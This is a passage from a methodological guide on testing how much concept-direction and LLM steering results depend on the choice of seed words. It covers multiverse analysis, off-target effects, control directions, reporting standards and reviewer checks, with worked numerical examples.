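An analyst can still get a preferred answer by choosing what goes into the grid. In the 120-specification example, leaving out list E raises the average score from 0.06 to 0.10 and the share of positive scores from 69% to 86%. Leaving out list A lowers them to 0.025 and 61%. In either case, the analyst could present the remaining 96 specifications as a complete curve.

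Published multiverse analyses of the same data have led to different conclusions. Rohrer and colleagues describe researchers who ran a specification curve analysis on three data sets on adolescents and concluded that any association between digital technology use and well-being is small. Other researchers disputed some of their choices, ran their own specification curve on the same data sets, and found a substantial negative association between girls' social media use and well-being.

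For the hurricane data, the three joint tests on the 1,728 specifications gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.85. Saraceno and Calcagnì varied only how they transformed four control variables, and their global test on the resulting 256 specifications gave a p-value of 0.047. They used a different test as well as a different grid, so the grid may not explain the whole difference in p-values. Eight of their specifications remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and all eight used the same transformations of wind speed and damage.

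Simonsohn and colleagues accept that experts will draw up different sets of analyses, but argue that selective reporting is harder to hide in a family of analyses than in a single one. They suggest that researchers register the curve in advance. For seed lists, the analyst can put the complete grid in the dated file with the admission rules, and use lists written by people who haven't seen any results. The report can give the average with each list left out in turn, as in the example above. If the analyst also publishes the code and the lists, a critic who thinks an important reading of kindness is missing can add a sixth list and rerun the grid in seconds.

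## Multiverse analysis of steering effects

Rerunning a grid with a sixth seed list takes far longer for steering effects than for association scores. Steering effects also depend on how the later layers process the shifted vector, so a list may produce a direction that places words sensibly but steers the model badly.

### Steering words in the embedding table

Kozlowski and colleagues ran what is probably the most detailed test of steering with directions built from seed words in an embedding table. They built directions for 28 features, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, using ten antonym pairs per feature and vectors from three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They checked the directions against a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on the same features, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. Across 301 words, the correlation between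 association scores and average ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the feature.

These are good results for such a simple method, though at a correlation of 0.3 the scores and ratings share only 9% of their variance. The 28 features may also be easier than most, because Kozlowski and colleagues left out twelve of the survey's 40 scales, some, such as deserving–undeserving, because they had too few antonym pairs.

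They also tested whitening, which rescales the table so that its vectors vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, whitening multiplies each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. For example, if a two-dimensional table has uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, whitening halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so the direction (4, 2) becomes (2, 2), a rotation of 18 degrees.

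Other researchers had proposed whitening to reduce off-target effects, meaning changes in features the analyst didn't intend to steer, but it lowered the average correlation with the human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that features overlap because their meanings are related, so removing the overlap distorts them. The analyst should therefore choose between whitened and unwhitened directions according to the purpose of the study, rather than treat them as equivalent options in one multiverse.

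For the steering test, they shifted a word's row by 0.35 of its length, rescaled it, and asked the model about a different feature. For example, they pushed "winter" towards "beautiful" and measured whether the model then associated it more with "kind" than with "cruel".

Some geometry suggests what to expect. Suppose the word's vector starts at right angles to the steering direction $d$. After the shift and the rescaling, its association score with $d$ is

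$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{1+0.35^2}}=0.33$$

If another feature's direction has a cosine of $c$ with $d$, and the word starts at right angles to both directions, the word's score on the other feature rises from zero to $0.33c$. Off-target effects should be roughly proportional to $c$ if the model's answers follow the scores.

Kozlowski and colleagues found this pattern in all three models. In the smallest model, the off-target effects between the most closely aligned features averaged about 10 percentage points. Many pairs of features had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and these cosines correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations between the same scales.

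The seed list helps determine $c$. A kindness direction built from pairs such as gentle–harsh would probably have a higher cosine with the soft–hard direction than one built from pairs about moral concern, so steering with it would also make words seem softer. The analyst can compute these cosines for every list before running the model.

However, the study does not test alternative antonym pairs. The appendix repeats the analyses on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, but always with one set of ten pairs per feature. We therefore don't know how much the 10 percentage points would change with other pairs. A test would also need to keep the questions fixed while the seed pairs change, because the study also uses its seed pairs as questions.

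### The follow-up on hidden states

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, moved the experiment from the embedding table to the hidden states, the activations between layers. They put each word into four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the resulting activations. Each of their 32 directions is the mean difference across ten antonym pairs. They added a direction, scaled to 0.33 times the activation's length, only at the positions of the word they were asking about.

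The lowest correlation with the human ratings was again about 0.3, and the highest exceeded 0.8. Off-target effects again grew with the cosine between directions. But steering was about ten times weaker in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, even on the target feature, so an effect size measured in a small model is a poor guide to the effect size in a large one.

Kozlowski and Boutyline checked that the four prompts performed similarly and that using only the last token's activation gave consistent results. They did not vary the antonym pairs, and their appendix adds only further analyses and two Qwen3 models.

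Many baseline probabilities for the smaller Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, were close to 0 or 1, where percentage points can understate a change in the odds. Moving from 1% to 2% and moving from 50% to 67% both roughly double the odds, but the first is a change of 1 percentage point and the second a change of 17. If baselines differ widely between prompts, the analyst should report changes in log-odds as well.

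No published study seems to have run a multiverse analysis of steering effects across seed lists. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) comes closest, with a measure of "sample sensitivity". The paper trains each steering method on five different subsets of 24 labelled examples per concept, keeping the steering strength and the random seed for training fixed. It then reports the standard deviation of the improvement across the five subsets, averaged over concepts, alongside the average improvement. An analyst could replace the five subsets with five independently written seed lists.

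### A crossed design

A multiverse for steering crosses every list with every strength and every prompt:

1. Build a direction from each list with the same formula, and scale all the directions to the same length.
2. Fix several strengths in advance, and steer towards both poles.
3. Write prompts that contain no seed word from any list.
4. Run every list at every strength on every prompt, and run each prompt once without steering.
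5. Do the same with a set of control directions.
6. Record the intended effect, the off-target effects and the fluency of the output.

Equal length matters because a list whose pairs point in less similar directions gives a shorter average direction. Under formula (3), eight pairs with an average cosine of 0.17 give a length of about 0.52, and eight pairs with an average cosine of 0.5 give 0.75. Without rescaling, the more coherent list's steering vector would be 43% longer at the same nominal strength.

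The analyst needs to test each list at several strengths because the best one may differ between lists and is hard to predict. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between steering performance and the distance between the positive and negative activations. In *From Stories to Features*, steering Qwen3-8B towards the negative pole of a concept worked best at a strength of 0.25 and less well at 0.5, while two other models kept improving up to 0.5. At a single strength, one list could have its largest effect while another has an effect well below its maximum. A dose-response curve for each list, plotting effect against strength, shows where each effect is largest.

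The analyst should test every seed list on the same prompts, because a list may work on some and fail on others. Wang and colleagues built a vector to steer from "treasury" to "bank". It worked on sentences that the model would have completed with "treasury" without steering. But when the model would have chosen "lender" or "branch", steering produced some other related word. The average effect can hide such failures, so the analyst should also report the share of prompts on which each list moves the output in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses this share as one measure of reliability.

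Off-target effects can be detected only with prompts that the steering can affect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) divides the gain in the target's probability by the change in the model's output distribution on 50 unrelated prompts. This measure suits a vector added throughout the text. But if the analyst changes only the embedding row for "winter", a prompt without "winter" will usually give exactly the same output (unless the model uses the same table for input and output), so the measure would show no damage. Off-target questions for such an edit should ask about "winter" on other features, such as size and danger.

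Fluency also needs a measure that fits the task. Kozlowski and colleagues divide the probability of one antonym by the total for both. This ratio can look normal even if the total has fallen from 90% to 2% and most of the probability is now on other words, so the report should include the total. For longer texts, *From Stories to Features* uses a language model to rate concept expression, relevance to the prompt and fluency separately from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. The paper also flags responses in which more than 30% of three-word sequences repeat. At a strength of 0.5, steering towards the negative pole triggered this flag in 47% of Qwen3-8B's responses but only 2% of Gemma 2's.

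### Random directions as controls

Almost any large steering vector changes a model's output, so the analyst has to compare the direction from each seed list with directions unrelated to the concept. *From Stories to Features* includes such a comparison for jailbreaks, prompts altered to get past a model's safety training. Steering Qwen3-8B away from harmful concepts cut its average score for harmful compliance from 0.527 to 0.079. Matched random directions cut it to 0.377, about a third of that drop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering cut the score from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions accounted for almost none of the drop.

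Purely random vectors may be too weak a control. In a middle block of Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward layer cancelled about 34% of a push in a random direction but only 19% of a push along a typical concept vector. Directions built from frequency-matched random words, as in the joint test for association scores, are a fairer control. The analyst should compare each list's effect with both the average and the spread of the effects of these random-word directions.

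### When the model repeats the seed words

A direction built from "kind" and "caring" may make a model write "kind" and "caring" without making the text any kinder. Some models use the embedding table for output as well as input, and there the repetition follows directly from the algebra. Suppose the analyst adds $\alpha d$ just before the output. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit of a positive seed word $p_i$ (its score before conversion to a probability) rises by

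$$\alpha\,p_i\cdot d$$

Under formula (2), this includes the term $\alpha\|p_i\|^2/n$, which is positive for any concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* likewise links successful steering to whether the direction gives the target token a high weight when projected onto the output vocabulary.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how word counts can mislead. They gave a model the opening "The government moved public reserves to the" and steered from "treasury" to "bank" with a direction from the embedding table. The model wrote about the bank of a river, but counting the word "bank" would make this a success. Wang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o as a judge and told it not to reward a mere mention of the target word. Its success-or-failure judgments matched the majority of three human annotators on 87% of 200 items.

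*From Stories to Features* measures the problem for vectors built from activations. For each of 20 concepts, it counts the 20 words most typical of the concept's stories. These words made up 1.87% of the words in unsteered responses, 2.83% at steering strength 0.25, and 3.99% at strength 0.5. Between those two strengths, the average steering score rose only from 1.33 to 1.35. In a separate test with much stronger steering, only "uses first-person" still earned credit for expression, and its text had collapsed into a repeated "I".

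To avoid counting repeated seed words as a steering effect, the analyst can write fixed-answer questions whose answer words appear in none of the lists, even in inflected form. For longer texts, the analyst can delete every list's seed words and their inflections before scoring the concept, and rate fluency on the original text. Deleting only the words of the list in use would treat the lists differently. Since kind text may properly contain the word "kind", the report should give the score with and without the deletion. If deletion shrinks one list's effect far more than the others', that effect was mostly repetition of seed words.

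### Five lists, five effects

Suppose five authors each write a list of seed words for kindness, and an analyst measures how much steering with each list's direction raises the probability that the model calls a set of words kind. At the main steering strength of 0.35, the effects are 14, 11, 9, 3 and −2 percentage points, each with a standard error of 1.5 points from sampling prompts.

With only list A, the analyst would have reported 14 ± 3. The mean over the five lists is 7, and their standard deviation is 6.4, so the standard error of the mean is $6.4/\sqrt5=2.9$. With so few lists, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about −1 to 15. The narrow interval for list A was correct for that list, but it did not apply to steering with kindness lists in general.

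More prompts would barely narrow the interval, because prompt sampling contributes only about 5% of the variance between the lists ($1.5^2/41.5$). Four times as many prompts would narrow it from ±8.0 to ±7.8, whereas ten lists with the same spread would give an interval from about 2 to 12.

This calculation treats the prompt errors of the five lists as independent. In a crossed design, all the lists share the same prompts, so an unusually responsive set of prompts would raise every effect without increasing the spread between lists. If the errors were entirely shared and the claim covered other prompts too, the standard error would be $\sqrt{2.9^2+1.5^2}=3.2$ and the interval about −2 to 16. The analyst can estimate the shared part by fitting a model with separate effects for lists and prompts.

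Someone who plans to steer with one new list needs a prediction interval. If the lists' effects are roughly normal, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth author's list runs from −13 to 27.

Control directions help to interpret the individual lists. If directions from random words give effects averaging zero with a standard deviation of 4, list A's effect is well outside their range. The effects of lists D and E, at 3 and −2, are within it, so E's negative effect is no evidence that the list steers towards cruelty.

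The other strengths might give these results:

| List | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.35 | Strength 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| E | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

List A ranks first at a steering strength of 0.35 but third at 0.55. An analyst who chose the most favourable strength for each list would report a mean of 10.8, which is higher than the mean at any single strength. Analysts should therefore use the same main strength for all lists and choose it in advance or on separate prompts, with a limit on lost fluency.

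### Why similar directions can steer differently

The analyst might hope to avoid these model runs by comparing the directions' cosines. For a small shift, the steering effect is approximately

$$E(L)\approx\alpha\|w\|\;g\cdot\frac{d_L}{\|d_L\|}$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the measured output changes as the vector moves along each coordinate. Only the part of $d_L$ that lies along $g$ affects the output, whereas the cosine between two directions counts all their coordinates.

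Suppose $g$ points along the first of three coordinates. The directions (0.2, 0.98, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.98) have the same steering effect, although their cosine is only 0.04. The direction (−0.1, 0.995, 0) has a cosine above 0.95 with (0.2, 0.98, 0), but its effect is half as large and has the opposite sign. The gradient also changes with the word and the prompt, so the directions from two lists may have similar effects on one set of questions and different effects on another.

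Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise the argument. They call steering vectors non-identifiable because the output can't reveal which of many vectors produced it. Let the matrix $J$ give the rate at which each output logit changes with each coordinate of the activations. If $Jv_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

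so adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ makes no difference to the output, as long as the shift is small enough for the linear approximation. The matrix varies between prompts, so exact equivalence would require a $v_0$ that has no effect on any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of inert directions from how activations vary, and acknowledge that they haven't verified that this matches the directions that $J$ ignores.

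The experiments compared two vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two models. One vector was the average difference between contrasting prompts, and the other was a principal component. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the classifier scores of the steered texts never differed by much more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison is limited because two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar scores.

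Venkatesh and Kurapath's own logit measurements also limit the claim. When they added a vector of equal length at right angles to $v$, the logits changed 54% to 105% as much as they had under the original steering. The added vectors were therefore far from inert, even if the classifiers could barely detect a difference. They point out that replacing $v$ with a random vector changed the logits more. But replacement removes $v$ as well as adding a new vector, so it would have a larger effect even if no direction were inert.

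Two seed lists can have the same effect on one coarse score while changing the rest of the output differently, so equal effects on kindness don't show that the people who wrote the lists mean the same thing by "kindness". The off-target measures may distinguish lists that have the same effect on the main score.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports similar evidence for vectors built from prompts. It compares seven ways of writing the training prompts for 36 behaviours, with and without instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall. Behaviours whose individual activation differences agreed more closely were easier to steer. That agreement resembles PairDir, but the comparison is between behaviours, so it doesn't show that the more coherent of two seed lists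 for kindness will steer better.

### Changing the words behind activation vectors

Two papers from autumn 2026 come closer to testing the choice of seed words, because they vary the words used to build a vector. Their main vectors come from activations, so the results may not apply to directions derived from an embedding table.

AutoLexSteer, Wang and colleagues' method, contrasts prompts that hint at a target word with prompts that hint at a related source word. For the target "bank", the source can be "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" or "fund". Cosine similarities between vectors from different source words were only about 0.3 to 0.4. Even these values may overstate how consistently the vectors represent the concept, since they all share the target word.

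Averaging five such vectors raised the average score on sentences that already suggested the target word from 1.28 with one source word to 1.46, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averaged vector also worked to some extent on sentences that suggested source words not used to build it, scoring 0.59. If the average cosine between single vectors is 0.35, the formula for two lists from the same pool predicts a cosine of 0.73 between two five-word averages. Results from a single source word are therefore a poor guide to the results of averaging several.

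Longer lists improved directions from the embedding table much less. With five source words instead of one, the score on the same kind of sentence rose only from 0.43 to 0.47, and perplexity still increased by 2.35. Wang and colleagues also tuned the layer and strength separately for these directions, but steering was poor at every setting. This strengthens the case against injecting embedding-built directions into the middle of a network.

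*From Stories to Features* tests how much ten of its vectors depend on particular words by changing the stories used to build them. For each concept, it replaces the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place" and rebuilds the vector. In Qwen3-8B, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine between 0.94 and 0.98 with the original. The cosine was 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words as a control left every cosine at 0.98 or higher.

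The vectors for most of these concepts therefore depend little on their 60 most distinctive words. But each vector averages hundreds of stories, and the text left after masking still conveys the concept, partly through many less distinctive related words. A direction computed from eight seed pairs uses no other text, so replacing the seed words replaces all of its source text. The masking test also compares only directions, and two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 could still have different steering effects.

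## Writing and judging the report

These methods help readers only if they can find the seed words. When Antoniak and Mimno gathered their 178 seed sets, they found some at undocumented web locations and others buried in code. For more than one project, sources contradicted each other. They never found the full list for one paper, and for several others they couldn't tell which set belonged to which experiment.

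### The minimum report

Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to trace where each seed list came from, test its properties, and compare it with alternatives. They also advise documenting every seed word, along with the reasoning and the definition of the concept. They want full lists kept outside the code, each with a unique label that matches the experiments. The table combines this advice with the results of the methods described so far.

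| Item | What to give | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | One or two sentences covering both poles, with a date | What the claim is about, and which rival lists would test it fairly |
| Seed lists | Every list in full, with a label, its author or source, and the reason for using it | How to rebuild each direction, and whether the lists are independent |
| Admission rules | The dated rules, the rejected words and the reason for each rejection | Whether the results could have influenced the choice of words |
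| Resampling | The unit (pair, single word or word family), the number of draws, and what stayed fixed | Which source of variation the interval covers |
| Seed-based interval | An interval for the main result, over draws from one list or over several authors' lists | How far other seed words might move the result |
| Largest influence scores | The two or three largest, naming the pairs, and the number of pairs whose removal reverses the result | Whether a few words determine the result |
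| Agreement between lists | Each list's result, the cosines between directions, and how many lists support the claim | Whether other people's seed words lead to the same conclusion |
| Multiverse figure | A specification curve that marks the seed list, with the median and the share of results on each side of zero | Which choices change the result |
| Code | The code, the lists as a data file, the model version and any prompts | How to repeat the analysis or add another list |

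Readers need the data file because printed seed lists can contain mistakes. For example, a table in the article by Stoltz and colleagues gives "Austatory" as a seed word for taste, presumably a misprint for "gustatory". They put their code and data in a permanent public archive, so a reader can check which word the analysis used.

Short and colleagues ask analysts to document the combinations they ran in a multiverse and those they excluded, with reasons for the exclusions. They also hold authors responsible for explaining the figure in words, because readers may misinterpret a plot of several hundred results.

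The report should also include failed runs. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three published social science studies with 144, 324 and 960 combinations of choices, and found that computations failed much more often than the literature suggests. In one study, language models classified sentences by German politicians. One model gave no usable answer for more than half of the sentences, and failure rates differed between parties, so leaving out the failures could bias comparisons between them. Steering carries a similar risk. If the direction from one seed list makes 30% of the answers unreadable and the direction from another makes only 2% unreadable, dropping those answers means comparing the two lists on different prompts.

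### Wording the conclusion

The wording should distinguish a seed list that weakens a result from one that reverses it. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) makes this distinction in a multiverse analysis of 3,072 specifications, each with four outcomes. Only six specifications reproduced the original study on all four. The rest fell into three groups of about equal size: those that left at least one claim unconfirmed, those that contradicted at least one, and those in which at least one model could not be fitted. Reporting only that 0.2% agreed would be accurate, but readers could not tell whether the other specifications contradicted the original claims or just failed to confirm them.

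Suppose five authors write seed lists for kindness from the same definition. The scores in all three rows are invented, and those for "strict" are the list averages from the multiverse example.

| Target word | Scores with lists A to E | Mean (95% interval over lists) |
|---|---|---|
| generous | 0.24, 0.27, 0.21, 0.25, 0.23 | 0.24 (0.21 to 0.27) |
| patient | 0.28, 0.17, 0.41, 0.05, 0.09 | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.38) |
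| strict | 0.20, 0.12, 0.07, 0.01, −0.10 | 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20) |

For "generous", all the lists agree, and the analyst can write:

> "Generous" scored as kind with all five independently written lists, and the scores were similar (0.21 to 0.27).

The range is more informative than the agreement in sign. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time, so matching signs from five seed lists are only moderate evidence.

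For "patient", the lists agree on the sign but not the size:

> "Patient" scored as kind with all five lists, but its score ranged from 0.05 to 0.41, so the strength of the association depends heavily on the seed words.

The analyst may still be able to claim that "patient" is kinder than some other word, if the order holds within each list.

For "strict", the lists disagree on the sign:

> "Strict" scored as kind with four lists and as unkind with the fifth (0.20 to −0.10), so its position depends on which seed words define kindness.

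Writing that "strict" is "slightly kind on average" would hide the disagreement. The next sentence should say how the fifth list differs, for instance that its pairs describe manner. Linde and colleagues do something similar in their reanalysis of a study of children's friendships. The original study had concluded that similarly helpful children are more likely to be friends, but only 47 of the 324 specifications gave an interval that excluded zero. Linde and colleagues call the hypothesis "suggestive" and report that the choice of similarity measure mattered most. Of those 47 specifications, 41 used the original study's measure.

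Scores from different lists can also differ in sign when they are all close to zero. If five lists gave scores between −0.02 and 0.02, the analyst should write that the association was negligible with all five.

A multiverse needs similar care because a rare result is not necessarily unlikely. Short and colleagues recommend treating every result from a defensible specification as possible, however few specifications produce it. Rohrer and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if every specification is justified. In the 120-specification example, the analyst would report that the median was 0.07, that 83 scores were positive, and that every specification with list E gave a negative score.

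### Why no cutoff for "stable" works everywhere

The same cosine can mean different things in two studies, which limits the use of a single cutoff such as 0.9, even though one would make reports easier to judge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors built from small samples with a reference vector built from 500 pairs of activations. For most of its 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9 and 150 for one above 0.95, and the paper concludes that about 150 pairs usually give a stable vector. This is a reasonable way to choose a sample size within one study, but the small samples come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Under the model used earlier for split halves, a cosine of 0.9 between the vectors from 100 pairs and from all 500 corresponds to 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100.

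Chance can also determine which side of a cutoff a figure falls on. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, one model's Yoruba sentiment directions had a split-half cosine of 0.101. When the researchers divided the same topics differently between choosing a layer and testing it, the figure ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. The researchers also rejected any layer where the similarity between the sentiment direction and a direction for sentence length exceeded a cutoff of 0.15. Trying cutoffs from 0.10 to 0.25 changed the chosen layer, or whether any layer qualified, in eight of 24 cases.

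The main objection to a universal cutoff is that stability depends on the claim. In place of the word "stable", the analyst can state the claim, the value at which it would fail, and the estimated chance that another author's list would make it fail. If $n$ lists give a mean of $\bar x$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and the claim fails below $x_0$, the analyst computes

$$t=\frac{\bar x-x_0}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

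and looks up the probability of a value above $t$ in the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Claim | Estimated chance that a sixth list contradicts it |
|---|---|
| "Generous" scores above zero | Under 0.1% |
| "Generous" scores above 0.20 | 9% |
| "Patient" scores above zero | 14% |
| "Strict" scores above zero | 33% |

The first two rows use the same five scores, so calling the results for "generous" stable or unstable would be ambiguous. The third shows that a sixth list could plausibly reverse a sign on which the first five agree. These estimates assume that the scores are roughly normal and that the sixth author resembles the first five. They may be wrong if either assumption fails, but a reader can check them, unlike an unexplained cutoff.

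A small spread does not by itself show that a steering method works well, because the method can be consistently weak or consistently harmful, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* points out.

### A reviewer's checks

Readers should first check what the interval covers. If an analyst resampled only prompts or target words, the interval doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of seed words, however many prompts there were. In the five-list steering example, the interval over prompts was less than half as wide as the interval over lists. WEAT's permutation test has the same limitation because it never changes the seed words. The caption or methods section should name everything that stayed fixed. For example, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* states that its accuracy intervals come from resampling topics while keeping the fitted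 classifier the same.

Several lists may provide little more information than one. Suppose five lists of eight pairs have six pairs in common, and the authors drew all the pairs from the same pool. Any two lists' average scores then have a correlation of 6/8, or 0.75, and by the earlier formula for correlated lists, the five are equivalent to only 1.25 independent lists. The reviewer should count the distinct pairs and ask where each list came from, because papers often reuse older seed words.

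The reviewer can compare the published list with the dated file to find seed words that the analyst removed after seeing results. If there is no dated file, an odd length or a missing obvious pair is a reason to ask, though not evidence of wrongdoing. Stoltz and colleagues acknowledge in a note that an analyst could keep adjusting the seed words to raise a direction's accuracy. The text2map software makes this quick because it scores every pair with one function call. The reviewer should ask for the result from the original list and the number of replacements the analyst tried.

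A multiverse analysis can include many specifications that barely differ. Linde and colleagues imagine an analyst with a billion observations who computes the average a million times, each time leaving out a different value near the mean. The averages would be practically identical, so the result would look very robust. A kindness multiverse with one seed list and 500 combinations of minor technical settings has the same fault, so the reviewer should count the independent seed lists in the grid, not the specifications. Short and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting how similar the specifications are, which for seed lists could mean giving the cosines between their directions. The opposite fault is a grid full of poor analyses, which makes a sound result look fragile. Linde and colleagues cite this criticism of a study with 3.6 billion combinations.

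Reporting only the best seed list is the hardest problem to detect, because nothing in the report shows that other lists were tried. Language models have made it easier to produce many lists and keep one. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had AI systems independently test the same hypothesis on the same data, and their conclusions differed widely. The paper warns that selective reporting becomes more tempting when defensible analyses are easy to produce, and calls for multiverse-style reporting and full disclosure of prompts. For seed lists written by a model, that means publishing the prompt and every list the model returned.

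Short and colleagues reject effect size as a way to rank analyses, because a biased measurement can also produce a large effect. If an author defends a seed list by saying it gave the strongest effect, the reviewer should ask how many lists the author tried and whether the author used separate data to choose among them.

A reviewer can also test the result by writing eight pairs of seed words from the concept definition before looking at the author's lists. With the published code, scoring the target words takes minutes. One contrary result shows that the claim needs support from more than one author's list, though it doesn't refute the paper.

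### Which method to use first

The easiest method to carry out depends on whether the analyst is short of computing time or of colleagues willing to help. The counts below are for eight pairs per list, the earlier 120-specification grid and a single steering strength.

| Method | Directions to build for association scores | Sets of model runs for steering | Other people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
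| Leave-one-seed-out influence | 9 | 9 | None |
| Bootstrap | 10,000 | About 200 | None |
| Five independently written lists | 5 | 5 | Four |
| Multiverse analysis | 120 | 120 | Four |

Association scores take so little computing that the methods differ mainly in human effort. Influence scores take the least effort, followed by the bootstrap, independent lists and the multiverse. For steering, five independent lists need the fewest model runs, followed by influence scores, the multiverse and the bootstrap.

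An analyst who can use only one method and wants to make a claim about kindness in general should collect lists from other people, because the less laborious methods can't reveal a reading of the concept that the original author never considered. Two lists in total can reveal a disagreement but are too few to estimate its size well, since a 95% interval for their mean extends 12.7 standard errors either way. The interval extends 4.3 standard errors with three lists and 2.8 with five.

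The second method should be influence scores, which show whether a few pairs explain why a list is unusual. If nobody else can write a list, the analyst can combine influence scores with a bootstrap, at least for association scores, and limit the claim to seed words of the same sort. Lists from language models are a possible stopgap, but lists from several similar models may count as the work of only one author.

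A full multiverse comes last because it needs the independent lists. Linde and colleagues suggest a "mini-multiverse" that covers only the most important choices, registered in advance. In the 120-specification example, the seed list and centring, including their combined effect, accounted for 98% of the variance. Ten specifications, crossing five lists with two centring options, would have captured nearly all of it.
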